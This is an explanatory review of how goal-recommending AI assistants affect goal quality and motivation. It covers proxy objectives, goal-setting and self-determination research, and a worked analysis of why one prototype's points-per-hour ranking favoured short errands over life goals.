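# How AI assistants that recommend goals affect the quality of people's goals and their motivation

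## What goal-recommending assistants do and how goals are judged

A goal-recommending assistant is software that selects, ranks, proposes or writes goals for a person, rather than only recording or tracking them. Examples include to-do apps that rank a user's projects, fitness trackers that set the next day's step count, and chatbots that turn a vague resolution into a goal with a deadline.

An assistant that recommends goals could go wrong in two unrelated ways. For example, a doctoral student with a half-finished thesis chapter, a conference abstract due on Friday, a pile of marking and a long-standing intention to get fit might ask an app what to work on next. The app might steer her towards a worse goal than she would have picked, because it maximises something other than her interests. Or it might give her a sensible goal that motivates her less than one of her own would have.

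People have good reasons to ask an assistant for goals. *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that a person typically pursues about 15 goals at once, and that small urgent tasks often displace important long ones. Samuel Bond and colleagues found in 2008 that people often overlooked objectives they later recognised as important. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) uses that finding to argue that software should propose goals for people to revise.

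### Degrees of help

Software can help the student a little or a lot, and the main differences lie in who chooses the goal and who words it.

| What the software does | What the student gets | Who chooses the goal | Who words it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A line that reads "finish chapter", with a tick box | She does | She does |
| Asks questions | "What would count as finished, and by when?" | She does | She does |
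| Criticises a draft | A remark that "work on the chapter" has no end point | She does | She does, then revises |
| Suggests options | Some example goals to take, change or ignore | She does, partly from the software's ideas | Either |
| Ranks her own goals | Advice to do the abstract first | The software, from her list | She does |
| Writes the goal | A finished goal, deadline included | The software | The software |

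Only the last three rows fit the strict definition of a goal-recommending assistant, but experiments often compare them with the milder kinds of help. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) separates guidance (step-by-step questions), suggestions (examples that arrive before the user has answered) and feedback (criticism of what the user has written). Lieder and colleagues built an assistant that ranks goals, with a button labelled "Which of these goals should I focus on first?". Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of help in the last row in *Optimized but Unowned*, where a large language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) wrote people's personal goals for them.

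The rows differ in which part of goal-setting the AI influences, so they don't form a single scale from less AI to more. A ranking assistant takes over the choice of goal but not its wording, while a chatbot that criticises drafts can change every word and still leave the choice to the person. In a long conversation, it also becomes hard to tell who contributed what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) measures each speaker's influence by splitting each goal into an outcome and a set of separately checkable requirements, tracking who creates, revises or deletes each requirement, and adding up the contributions. The method covers only stated goals.

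An assistant can also infer goals from documents, meetings and messages. Molinaro and colleagues see a basic difficulty with this, because these records describe what a person has already done, while a goal is something she wants to happen next. They would distinguish inferred goals from goals the person has endorsed.

### Proxy objectives

Software that ranks goals needs a quantity to rank them by. Nobody can directly measure how much better the student's life will go if she finishes the chapter first, so designers pick something they can measure. This is called a proxy objective, and the system maximises it in place of what its user or designer wants.

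In the annual Reading Challenge on Goodreads, a website where readers log and review books, members pledge to read a certain number of books in the year. For members who had fallen behind, Sharon (2025) listed titles under 250 pages in *100 Very Short Books to Help You Finish Your 2025 Reading Challenge*. The list was harmless enough, and Sharon also told readers that they could just change the target. But suppose software recommended books only to maximise the count. Someone with 60 hours of reading time left in the year, at 40 pages an hour, can read 2,400 pages, which is twelve books of 200 pages or three of 800. The software would never recommend an 800-page novel, even to a reader who had meant to read it for a decade.

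A member commenting on Goodreads' *32 Short (and New) Books*, a similar list for the 2019 challenge, disliked the idea that the challenge was biasing them against longer books and wished it counted pages instead. Counting pages would fix that, but a long, padded thriller would then count for more than a short book of difficult poems.

Still, the count is a reasonable measure at first. A person who reads nothing and then pledges twelve books will probably read more and be glad of it. But once the easy gains have run out, the way to raise the count is to pick thinner books. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same rise and fall in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. Optimising a proxy for the true objective at first improves that objective too, but eventually the correlation between them breaks down and further optimisation makes the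 true objective worse. The paper finds this pattern with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of proxy and true rewards. An assistant that works well when people use it lightly may therefore work badly when they follow its recommendations exactly.

When a system optimises a proxy for what people value, the losses fall on whatever the proxy leaves out. In the worst case that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers, a content recommender cuts the diversity of its content arbitrarily, with no gain in advertising revenue. Under a milder assumption of efficiency, the system reduces an attribute missing from the proxy only when doing so increases the proxy. In that case, small changes that increase even an incomplete proxy also increase what the person values, provided that the proxy includes the attributes that matter most to them right now. The result in *The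 Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) is more encouraging. In its deliberately simple model of a platform that can show several items at once, the policy that maximises engagement serves users poorly, but another policy gives users close to the best possible value with almost no loss of engagement.

People also choose badly without software. *Psychology of task management* reports an experiment with a game in which players had to manage several tasks. Players who scored low on rational thinking preferred to start with a smaller task, and concentrated on small tasks whether or not that was efficient. An assistant could choose better than these players even if it judged goals by a mediocre proxy. But it could also reinforce their habit if the proxy happens to reward small tasks.

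### Why goals affect behaviour

The standard account of how goals motivate people is goal-setting theory, developed by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. As Chi and colleagues summarise it, goals work through direction, effort, persistence and the choice of strategy. If a student resolves to send an abstract by Friday, she focuses on the abstract instead of her inbox, works harder, and returns to it after a bad day. She also looks for a method, such as borrowing the structure of an abstract accepted last year.

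A goal's effect on performance depends on feedback, ability, the complexity of the task, the person's belief that she can do it, and above all her commitment, meaning her determination to pursue the goal and unwillingness to drop it. Specific goals that are hard but attainable tend to produce the best performance. But Schimpf and colleagues note that for an unfamiliar and complex task, a goal of learning how to do it works better than a target for results. Software that turns every goal into a number with a deadline will therefore sometimes produce the wrong kind of goal.

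SMART is a checklist that captures part of the theory. George Doran published it in 1981 as advice for managers, with the letters standing for specific, measurable, assignable, realistic and time-related. Most people now use some version of specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Write 3,000 words of the methods chapter by 30 June" passes, whereas "get on with the thesis" fails nearly every item. Formal goal quality is how well a goal's wording meets such a checklist. Language models are good at improving it because they can add a number and a date to almost any goal.

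A well-formed goal still doesn't specify what the student will do at a particular time. An implementation intention is an if-then plan that ties an action to a specific cue, such as "If I sit down with my first coffee, then I open the methods file before my email." Peter Gollwitzer, who proposed the idea, argued that such a plan makes the action more likely to start automatically when the cue occurs. Schimpf and colleagues cite research finding that people write weaker implementation intentions alone than with professional guidance, so this is an obvious place for an assistant to help.

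Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do what is required. Researchers measure it both as a general trait and for specific goals. A student may well be confident in general but doubt that they can write 3,000 words by 30 June.

Goals also differ in psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own. Jon Pierce and colleagues described three ways this feeling develops: controlling the thing, investing oneself in it, and knowing it intimately. A student does all three by thinking through what matters this term, rejecting two possible goals and struggling over the wording. Chi and colleagues argue that receiving the same sentence from an app involves none of them. They add that ownership matters more for a goal than for an email, because an email has served its purpose once it is sent, while a goal is useful only if its owner acts on it.

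Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, concerns whether people experience their behaviour as their own choice or as a response to pressure. According to the theory, a goal that comes from outside can become a person's own over time through a process called internalisation. A goal's self-concordance is the degree to which a person pursues it out of their own interests and values rather than pressure or guilt. A person can have a self-concordant goal without feeling ownership of it, or feel ownership of a goal that is not self-concordant. For example, a student may feel that an app imposed a goal on her even though it fits her values exactly, or feel full ownership of a dull goal that she wrote herself.

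Chi and colleagues think that feeling ownership of a goal leads to autonomous motivation and self-concordance. This is plausible for goals people have just written. In general, the reverse seems about as plausible, since people may feel that a goal is theirs because it already fits what they care about. If so, a well-informed assistant could recommend goals that people would readily adopt.

### From wording to action

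An experimenter can judge a goal at four points, and the studies of assistants differ a good deal in which ones they pick.

Human or machine raters judge a goal's formal quality by scoring its text against a rubric. Perceived goal quality is the user's own judgement of how useful, interesting, far-sighted and attainable the goal is; Lieder and colleagues measured it with parts of a questionnaire on goal characteristics. To measure motivation, researchers ask people how committed they feel or how many hours they plan to spend on the goal. Measuring later action requires a follow-up; Chi and colleagues asked people two weeks later whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each goal.

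A gain at one of these points often doesn't carry over to the others. "Read twelve books under 250 pages by 31 December" scores very well on the SMART checklist but may be useless to someone who wants to read a long novel. Formal quality is therefore a proxy objective, and a designer who tunes a chatbot to produce high SMART scores may not get more useful goals. Perceived quality has a similar weakness because it includes attainability. An assistant could raise that part of the score by recommending trivial goals, even as usefulness fell.

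People can think a goal is good without wanting to pursue it. Most people agree that they should see the dentist, for example, but they may not want to go. Even a strongly motivated person may not act, because they lack time or a cue to start. Implementation intentions are meant to fill this gap between motivation and action.

People can act energetically on a bad goal, so whether they act is not enough to judge the goal by. Molinaro and colleagues observe that finding a more important goal may be a good outcome even if the person then completes fewer goals. For example, a student who swaps five errands for one hard chapter will do worse on any count of finished items.

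### How to read the experiments

Researchers in this field report most results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If one group's commitment averages 5.0 on a seven-point scale, the other's averages 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group then scores above about 69% of the lower group. At a d of 1, the figure is about 84%. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A very large d may reflect a small spread more than a big difference, so it helps to look at the raw averages too.

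A preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses and planned analyses that researchers file before they collect data. It makes it hard to present a chance pattern as a prediction, but it does not improve a bad questionnaire.

Control groups matter more here than in many fields because using an assistant changes several things at once. Lieder and colleagues compared three groups: one received goal suggestions from their algorithm, an active control group used the same app but received random suggestions, and a passive control group set goals without the app. Comparing the first group with the active control group isolates the effect of how the algorithm chooses goals. Comparing it with the passive control group measures the effect of the whole experience, including entering goals into the app and receiving a suggestion from software.

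Mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a measured intermediate variable, needs the most caution. Suppose an assistant lowers ownership by 2 points, and among people with the same kind of help, each extra point of ownership is associated with 0.6 points more commitment. The indirect effect is then −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 points. If commitment fell by 1.5 points in total, the analyst reports that ownership mediated 80% of the effect.

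The 0.6 is the least secure estimate because the experimenters randomly assigned the assistant but not ownership. Someone who cares a lot about the subject of a goal may report high ownership and high commitment for that reason alone. By measuring ownership first and action two weeks later, researchers can rule out that the action produced the ownership, but not that a common cause produced both. To address that, they would need to change ownership itself, for example by letting a random half of the participants rework the goal before starting, though the rework might also improve the goal.

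## When another person sets the goal

Psychologists have studied for decades how people's motivation changes when a manager, teacher or coach sets their goals. Their experiments are a good guide to how an AI's suggestions are likely to affect motivation. If people work less hard for any goal they didn't choose, even a good suggestion from an assistant is at a disadvantage. But if they work just as hard under certain conditions, designers can try to reproduce those conditions.

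### How Latham and Erez settled their dispute

Gary Latham (2001) recalls that he came to goal setting when timber-industry managers asked him how to get more output from pulpwood workers, many of whom had less than a high-school education. He found the answer in Edwin Locke's early experiments, where people with a specific, high target for the number of sums to solve or toys to build did better than people urged to do their best.

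Psychologists have disagreed about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Latham's laboratory ran several experiments on this question. In one, reported in *The Motivational Effects of Participation Versus Goal Setting on Performance* (Latham and Steele, 1983), college students assembled toys. Latham came to believe that taking part in setting a goal made little difference to commitment or performance. Miriam Erez, an Israeli psychologist, disagreed, believing that people accepted a goal after discussing it in a group and that their acceptance and commitment predicted how well they performed. Both had evidence from earlier studies, according to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective by SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists.

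Latham and Erez then systematically reviewed each other's studies and together designed four experiments to find out why their results differed, with Locke as mediator. Locke had developed goal-setting theory with Latham, so he was not an outsider, but Erez had an equal part in the work. The three ran the experiments at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland and published them in 1988.

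The main cause was how the experimenters had spoken to the people with assigned goals. Erez had given them very brief instructions ("tell"), while Latham had also given a reason for the goal ("tell and sell"). For example, an experimenter using "tell" might say to a doctoral student, "Write 3,000 words by 30 June." Using "tell and sell", the experimenter would add, "because your committee meets in July, and most students at your stage manage about that much." When the experimenter gave a reason, assigned goals motivated people about as well as goals set jointly, so Erez's curt instructions had put assigned goals at a disadvantage.

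Latham and colleagues found that four other differences in procedure had also contributed:

- how difficult the goals were
- whether people had set personal goals before the experimenter introduced the assigned ones
- whether the instructions built up people's confidence that they could succeed
- whether the instructions told people to reject goals they disliked

A student who has already decided to write 2,000 words has to give up her own goal to accept an AI assistant's target of 3,000, while a student who had no target gives up nothing. Users' average commitment to suggested goals may also be lower when an assistant invites them to discard any they dislike, simply because more users do so, but that would be a poor reason to remove the option.

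Comparing "telling" people a goal with "selling" it to them doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because a sales pitch is also longer than an order and usually friendlier. Some of the benefit may come from courtesy or from the impression that the experimenter had thought about the goal. Participation also had a benefit unrelated to motivation. According to a summary in *Managing in the new normal* (Monzani, Mateu and colleagues, 2022), discussing a goal helped team members exchange information and find better strategies for reaching it. An assistant that discusses a goal with its user could therefore be useful even if the conversation didn't increase her commitment.

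*When the Going Gets Tough*, a later review by Ntoumanis, Healy and colleagues (2013), gives more weight to choice. It cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Howard Klein and colleagues, in which volition, defined as having a voice in determining the goal, predicted performance more strongly than the other personal factors examined. This is compatible with the 1988 result if a good explanation makes people feel that they have agreed to the goal they were given, though neither piece of work tested that.

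### Choice under two kinds of manager

The joint experiments compared assigned goals with goals that people set together with someone else. Monzani and colleagues point out that these experiments left out goals people set alone, which are the natural comparison for a personal assistant. They tried to fill this gap with an experiment that simulated remote work.

The researchers analysed data from 214 students and part-time workers at a Spanish university. Working at a computer, each participant played a manager in a fictitious start-up and had six tasks to complete in each of two sessions a week apart. Some tasks had a correct answer, and others required a minimum number of ideas. The researchers randomly chose whether each participant was assigned goals, set their own or was told to do their best. They also randomly chose which of two videos from the chief executive each participant saw,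 with the same amateur actor in both. In one he presented himself as open, self-aware and principled, which management researchers call authentic leadership. In the other he stressed that only success would be rewarded, and told people not to deviate from the firm's rules.

Overall, the way goals were set had no significant effect on how many goals people attained, how committed they felt or how well they thought they had worked. What mattered was the combination with the type of leader, as the average number of goals attained in the second session shows:

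| Type of goal | Leader who stressed rewards and rules | "Authentic" leader |
|---|---|---|
| "Do your best" | 3.86 of 6 | 4.22 of 6 |
| Assigned | 4.36 of 6 | 4.26 of 6 |
| Self-set | 3.70 of 6 | 4.64 of 6 |

People with assigned goals did about equally well under both leaders, but people who set their own goals did much better under the authentic one, by almost a whole task. Under the leader who stressed rules, people who set their own goals attained fewer of them than people with assigned goals did, although Monzani and colleagues report no test of that difference. The offer of choice probably clashed with the rest of his message. People who have just been told not to deviate from the norm may not believe they are free to set their own goals.

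Participants in the self-set condition also had fairly limited choice. They could raise a target or take extra time for one task at the expense of the others, but they could not set an easier goal than the software proposed, like users of an app that proposes a step count and only lets them raise it. The video was another weakness, because in the first session the women, who made up two thirds of the sample, did not rate the two leaders differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence that choice does not automatically help than it is for any particular style of leadership.

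An assistant can also leave a person's goal unchanged and supply only the plan for reaching it. In a 2009 trial by Christopher Armitage, some people wrote their own implementation intentions (if-then plans) for drinking less, and others received ready-made ones from the experimenter. Both kinds of plan reduced drinking, and the self-made plans had no clear advantage. This was only one trial on one habit, but the result makes sense because a person who already wants to drink less loses very little by using someone else's wording for the plan.

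### Reasons for pursuing a goal

A person can have her own reasons for pursuing a goal that someone else set. Ntoumanis and colleagues studied this in two exercise-bike experiments in which the researchers set the same goal for every participant.

The goal was to complete ten two-minute cycling stages. Resistance rose with every stage, and the researchers scaled it to each person's power in an earlier test so that fitter athletes had no advantage. The trial ended if a rider dropped below 70 revolutions per minute for more than five seconds. Before starting, 100 athletes from sports other than cycling and triathlon rated their reasons for pursuing the goal. Enjoyment, challenge and personally important information counted as autonomous motives. Feeling that others expected it, or that they would be embarrassed not to try, counted as controlled motives.

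The riders completed five stages on average. Riders who were one standard deviation higher in autonomous motivation lasted about half a standard deviation longer (standardised coefficient = 0.50). Controlled motives did not significantly predict persistence. Riders with autonomous motives tended to see the rising difficulty as a challenge and try harder, while those with controlled motives tended to see it as a threat and mentally give up. The persistence results fit a meta-analysis that Ntoumanis and colleagues cite, in which autonomous motivation was moderately related to progress on goals (d = 0.42) and controlled motivation was practically unrelated to it (d = −0.02).

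Athletes who enjoy hard exercise may just be tougher, so in the second experiment the researchers tried to change the motives. They randomly assigned 90 other athletes to watch one of three videos, supposedly from an unrelated study, and analysed 84 of them. In the videos, an actor described an upcoming task as interesting and enjoyable, said he or she would feel guilty about not doing it, or didn't mention motives. The athletes then rode an average of 4.59 stages after the video about interest, 3.44 after the one about guilt and 4.23 after the neutral one. The difference between interest and guilt is large (d of roughly 0.8). Most of it lies between guilt and neutral, which suggests that pressure reduced the number of stages more than interest increased it, although Ntoumanis and colleagues warn that the comparison with the neutral video may be a statistical artefact.

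The second experiment deserves little weight because a short video of a stranger is a weak way to change someone's motives, and psychologists have often failed to replicate effects of this kind. The researchers also checked only what the athletes thought of the actor's motives, not whether the athletes' own motives changed. Still, the first experiment shows that people can have autonomous reasons for pursuing a goal somebody else set, and that these reasons are associated with persistence when the goal gets hard. The researchers suspect the difference would be smaller for easy goals. If so, a short trial of an assistant with easy goals could miss a motivational problem that appears later.

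People can also fail to keep goals they set themselves, such as New Year's resolutions. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach, 2025) followed 2,000 American adults through a year, and 577 of them answered all four surveys. The study measured intrinsic motivation by asking how enjoyable and engaging the resolution was to pursue, and extrinsic motivation by asking how useful, important and life-changing it was. Extrinsic motivation was higher, at 6.27 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.41 for intrinsic. But only intrinsic motivation predicted how well people stuck to their resolution by the next survey.

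The effect was modest. Intrinsic motivation one standard deviation higher in January was associated with adherence about 0.22 standard deviations higher in April, and the corresponding figures for the two later periods were 0.10 and 0.08. The coefficients for extrinsic motivation were all close to zero. Adherence at one survey did not significantly predict intrinsic motivation at the next, so there was no clear evidence that keeping a resolution made people enjoy it more. Woolley and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with an app for checking the health effects of products. Participants asked to focus on intrinsic reasons for using the app used it more over 24 hours than those asked to focus on extrinsic ones. The effect was smaller than the researchers had expected, and results from one day of app use may not apply to a year-long resolution.

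The two research teams classify motives differently. Ntoumanis and colleagues counted both personal importance and enjoyment as autonomous motives. Woolley and colleagues treated importance as extrinsic and found that it did not predict adherence. Enjoyment may therefore also account for most of the effect in the cycling study.

This creates a problem for assistants designed around what people say they want. When Woolley and colleagues asked people about 20 popular resolutions, importance was a far better predictor than enjoyment of which ones they would choose. People also tended to believe that importance would matter more than enjoyment for sticking to a goal. An assistant could therefore recommend important goals that users sincerely agree to but give up by April. It might do better to help them find an enjoyable way to pursue the same goal, such as a walking group for someone who wants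 to get fit.

### Does goal-setting theory assume self-set goals?

In a 2026 experiment, Chi and colleagues had a language model write people's goals. They argue that classical goal-setting theory assumes people set their own goals. If that were true, the theory would be of little use for understanding goals that come from an assistant.

The claim misdescribes the theory. Much of the classical evidence came from goals that an experimenter or a manager assigned. In 1975, for example, Latham and James Baldes gave drivers of logging trucks the goal of loading to 94% of the legal weight limit, and average loads rose from about 60% of the limit to about 90%. Locke, Latham and Erez's definition of commitment, which Monzani and colleagues quote, also applies to a goal "regardless of its origin". The dispute between Latham and Erez likewise depended on the theory covering goals that people did not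 set themselves.

The classical studies don't show that people will accept personal goals from software as readily as they accept production targets at work. Most participants were employees or laboratory volunteers, who expect others to tell them what to do. Someone deciding how to spend her evenings doesn't expect this, and may resent a goal that she would have accepted from her manager without a thought. Laboratory tasks also tend to last minutes or hours, whereas personal goals can take months.

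The evidence does show that a goal need not be less motivating just because someone else set it. Motivation can fall when people aren't given a reason for the goal, and probably also when they have no choice about it or don't believe the choice is real. If the same holds for AI, an app that displays only "Write 3,000 words by 30 June" should motivate a student less than one that also explains why it chose that goal and lets the student change it. An experiment that compares only the unexplained goal with one the student wrote would then exaggerate the harm of having an AI set the goal, because it would also measure the effect of the missing explanation.

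But a persuasive explanation can also raise commitment to a bad goal. Nothing in the 1988 experiments suggests that a reason has to be good to have this effect. An assistant that optimises a poor proxy and explains its suggestions persuasively could do more damage than a curt one, because the student would probably ignore the curt assistant's bad suggestions.

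## How one assistant ranked goals by points per hour

Lieder and colleagues built an assistant to help people choose important long-term goals over small urgent ones, but it favored the small urgent ones. In an experiment with 259 people, users rated its suggestions as less useful than goals it had picked at random. Most of the design was sensible, and its algorithm had already worked for a different purpose.

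### From a life goal to a recommendation

The web app first asked the user for the most important goal she wanted to achieve in her lifetime and roughly how much work it would take. It fixed this goal's value at 100%. Suppose the doctoral student enters "write a novel" and estimates 2,000 hours.

On the next page she could split the novel into milestones, such as an outline and a first draft, and add other goals. She estimated the value of each additional goal as a percentage of the novel's value, and how many hours each goal and milestone would take.

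She then clicked the button to find out which goal to focus on first. The app added an item called "everything else" to each goal, to cover the hours that the milestones didn't account for. If the outline and first draft came to 900 hours, "everything else" took the other 1,100. A server ran a planning algorithm for two or three seconds to give each item a number of points. The app then divided each milestone's points by its hours and ranked the milestones by the result. It recommended the top milestone's goal first and the second-ranked milestone's goal next, and listed the rest under "Your other goals are".

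The order depended entirely on the student's own estimates and the rule that combined them.

### How the points work

The points came from optimal gamification, a method that Falk Lieder had developed with the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths to reduce procrastination. Writing a thesis chapter, for example, is unpleasant now and pays off months later, while watching television is pleasant immediately. Optimal gamification adds points to each action so that the best action in the long run also looks best now.

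The underlying mathematics is called reward shaping, and it comes from reinforcement learning, where engineers give a system extra rewards to help it learn faster. Careless extra rewards can backfire. If an app gives someone points for every kilo lost but takes none away for a kilo regained, the best way to score is to lose and regain the same kilo forever. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards don't change which course of action is best if they have this form:

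F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the current situation and s′ is the situation after the action. Φ gives every situation a number, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1, any route that returns to its starting point earns zero extra reward, so nobody can collect extra points by repeating a loop.

Optimal gamification sets Φ to V\*, the total reward a person can still expect from a given situation if she makes the best possible choices. Someone who considers only the immediate reward r plus the points then judges each action by r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). V\*(s) is the same for every action she could take now, so she prefers the action with the highest r + γV\*(s′), which is also the best choice in the long run.

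Suppose the student needs all three evenings before a deadline to finish a chapter worth 100 to her. The effort of an evening's writing counts as −10, and the pleasure of an evening's television as +3. If γ is 1, her situation is worth 100 − 30 = 70 at the start. After an evening of writing it is worth 100 − 20 = 80, so writing earns 10 points, which exactly offsets the effort. After an evening of television she can no longer finish the chapter, and the best she can expect is 6 from two more evenings of television. Television therefore earns 6 − 70 = −64 points, which far outweighs the pleasure.

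The proof assumes that the chapter is worth 100 to her. If it is really worth 5, the points will push her just as reliably towards a chapter she should abandon.

### Experiments with goals people had already chosen

In 2019, Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues published four experiments testing optimal gamification. In the first, players flew a plane between six cities, and often missed the best route because it included a large loss. Without help, the median player lost 18.75 points per round. When the researchers added the optimal points to the profits on the map, the median player gained 5. A simpler bonus for every flight towards the most profitable city did not significantly help. In the second experiment, the researchers showed the points as stars. The stars helped when their number already included the profit from the flight, but not when players had to add the two themselves.

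The other two experiments used a to-do list. In one, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments and earned $20 if they finished them all. About 85% of people with optimal points finished, compared with 56% of those who had no points or the same number for every task. The points mainly helped people get started, since 95% of those who completed the first assignment, across all groups, completed the rest.

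The last experiment was the closest to a choice between goals. People could work on two projects that each took about an hour and a half, but one paid $20 and the other $1. Only 11% of people with optimal points worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of people without points and 42% of people whose points depended only on the length of each task. Completion of the $20 project did not differ significantly (42% with optimal points and 35% without). People with optimal points did not report feeling less autonomous or more manipulated, though these comparisons included only 49 people.

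This is decent evidence that well-chosen points can help people pursue a goal they have already accepted. But the researchers knew that one project was worth $20 and the other $1 because they were paying for both, whereas nobody knows what the student's novel is worth. *Digital Companions for Goal-Setting, Goal-Achievement, and Self-Improvement*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes plans to extend the method to planning and goal-setting, where users would have to supply the values.

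### Software for long to-do lists

The 2019 method was too slow for ordinary to-do lists because it had to consider every combination of finished and unfinished tasks. With 20 tasks, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021) describes a solver, first released in 2020, that plans the order of goals separately from the tasks within each goal. If the 20 tasks are split evenly among five goals, that leaves 2⁵ + 5 × 2⁴ = 112 combinations. The prototype used this solver.

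The solver multiplies every time estimate by 1.39 because people tend to underestimate how long tasks take. It also includes a "slack-off" option, so a plan can leave out goals that aren't worth the effort. The designers gave this option a small arbitrary value because they had not yet measured how much people value their leisure.

*Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) extended the solver to handle several layers of subgoals, as well as goals that a person can't finish in time. In the paper's example, the most valuable goal is worth 5,000 but needs 505 units of work within 50 units of time. Once the user has completed the two feasible goals, the best remaining task for the third earns 7 points while slacking off earns about 10, so the plan stops there. In 28 test cases, a simulated worker who always chose the task with the most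 points did exactly as well with the solver's points as with points from a full calculation. The tests checked the arithmetic, but not whether real people's goals are worth the values they enter.

### Why quick goals won

A simplified version of the ranking treats each goal as a single block of work and divides the user's value by her hours. Suppose the student enters three goals:

| Goal | Value | Hours | Value per hour |
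|---|---|---|---|
| Write a novel | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Prepare a conference talk | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Renew her passport | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The passport scores 40 times as high as the novel, which is what she most wants to do with her life. Even with a value of 1%, the bottom of the scale, it would still score 20 times as high. On a scale from 1% to 100%, one goal can be at most 100 times as valuable as another, but it can easily take thousands of times as long. A life goal can score higher than a one-hour errand worth 1% only if it takes less than 100 hours, and few life goals are that short.

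In the real calculation, the solver first converted the values into points for each milestone, which probably made the problem worse. Stojcheski and colleagues add the same number of points to every task so that the points for all tasks add up to the total value of the goals. This doesn't change which task has the most points, but it distorts a ranking by points per hour. Suppose a one-hour task earns 10 points and a four-hour task earns 40, so that both earn 10 per hour. If every task gets an extra 600 points, the short task earns 610 per hour and the long one 160.

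Stojcheski and colleagues print a student's to-do list for one Monday that shows how large the effect can be. The last column here applies the prototype's rule to their numbers:

| Task | Value of its goal | Estimated time | Points | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve maths exercises | 1,000 | 4 h 11 min | 686 | 164 |
| Type up the solutions | 1,000 | 1 h 24 min | 684 | 489 |
| Read a philosophy paper | 500 | 2 h 47 min | 683 | 245 |
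| Read the exam regulations | 5,000 | 1 h 24 min | 619 | 442 |

The points are almost equal, so dividing by hours mostly ranks the tasks from shortest to longest. The exercises fall from first place to last. The ranking also puts typing up the solutions before solving the exercises, because this version of the solver could not mark one task as depending on another. The later solver also gives nearly equal points to tasks within the same goal. In the example by Consul and colleagues, a task of one time unit and a task of ten both earn about 283 points.

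The mathematical guarantee behind optimal gamification applies to choosing the task with the most points, not the most points per hour. Once the solver has added a constant to every score, the points also no longer measure the value of finishing a task. Ranking by points per hour may have seemed natural because Stojcheski and colleagues define productivity as the value a person generates in a fixed amount of time.

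### When the ratio is the right rule

Ranking by value per hour solves a well-known scheduling problem. A single machine has to process a set of jobs one at a time, and each job costs money for every hour until it is finished. Wayne Smith proved in 1956 that the total cost is lowest if the machine takes the jobs in order of their hourly cost divided by their processing time, starting with the highest. This is called Smith's rule.

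The proof compares doing two neighbouring jobs in either order. Suppose the student loses 100 points for every hour the novel is delayed and 2 points for every hour the passport is delayed. Renewing the passport first delays the novel by one hour, so she loses 100 points. Finishing the novel first delays the passport by 2,000 hours, so she loses 4,000. She should renew the passport first, even though the novel matters 50 times as much.

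So the prototype's recommendation would have been right if the student were going to finish everything on her list anyway and only had to choose the order. Most people have some days like this. If she has a free Saturday and six chores, it makes sense to do the quick, valuable ones first.

But people don't complete all their life goals. New errands keep arriving, and if the student always picks the goal with the highest ratio, she may never start the novel. Smith's rule assumes a fixed list, so she would eventually get to the novel.

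The ratio can also fail when time is limited and an unfinished goal is worth little. Suppose she has 30 free hours before she moves abroad. Recording her grandmother's memories would take all 30 and is worth 60 points, or 2 per hour. Selling an old bicycle takes one hour and is worth 3 points. Selling the bicycle ranks higher, but it leaves her too little time to finish the recordings, so she ends up with 3 points instead of 60.

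Smith's rule also requires the harm from delay to build up at a steady rate, but Lieder and colleagues asked users how valuable it would be to achieve a goal, which is a different quantity. The novel may be worth just as much if she finishes it a year later, while an expired passport can suddenly become a serious problem the week before a flight. The earlier solver could account for such dates through deadlines, but Lieder and colleagues didn't ask users for deadlines.

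The app was also meant to suggest which goal to prioritise over the next month. A one-hour errand is a poor choice for the month's priority, even if she should do it this afternoon.

### Errors in users' estimates

Lieder and colleagues concluded that the ranking usually depended more on how little time a goal would take than on its value. They suggest that users underestimated how much more valuable their most important goals were than their smallest ones. Earlier research had found that people are less sensitive to differences between large values, and the scale from 1% to 100% may have made this worse. Users probably also underestimated the time some seemingly small goals would take, which raised those goals' points per hour.

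These explanations are plausible but untested. They also depend on users having judged the recommended goals correctly. Lieder and colleagues don't discuss the constant that the solver adds to every task. If the prototype's server added it too, short milestones would have had a large advantage even with perfect estimates.

To improve the time estimates, Lieder and colleagues propose showing users how long similar goals took other people. This should work well for passports and conference talks, which have many comparable cases, but less well for an unusual life goal. It also wouldn't change the student's recommendation. If the passport really takes three hours, its value per hour falls to 0.67, which is still 13 times the novel's. If she learns that novels usually take 3,000 hours, the novel's value per hour falls to 0.03 and the gap widens again. Multiplying every time estimate by 1.39 wouldn't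 change the ranking either, because it divides every goal's value per hour by the same amount.

Better estimates of value could make more difference. The novel would take 2,000 hours, so it would have to be worth more than 2,000 times as much as the passport to come first. That seems reasonable for the most important thing in someone's life, but the app gave her no way to enter a ratio that large. A different interface could ask how many errands like this she would give up to finish the novel. But she might struggle to say whether the answer is 500 or 50,000, and the recommendation would depend on her choice.

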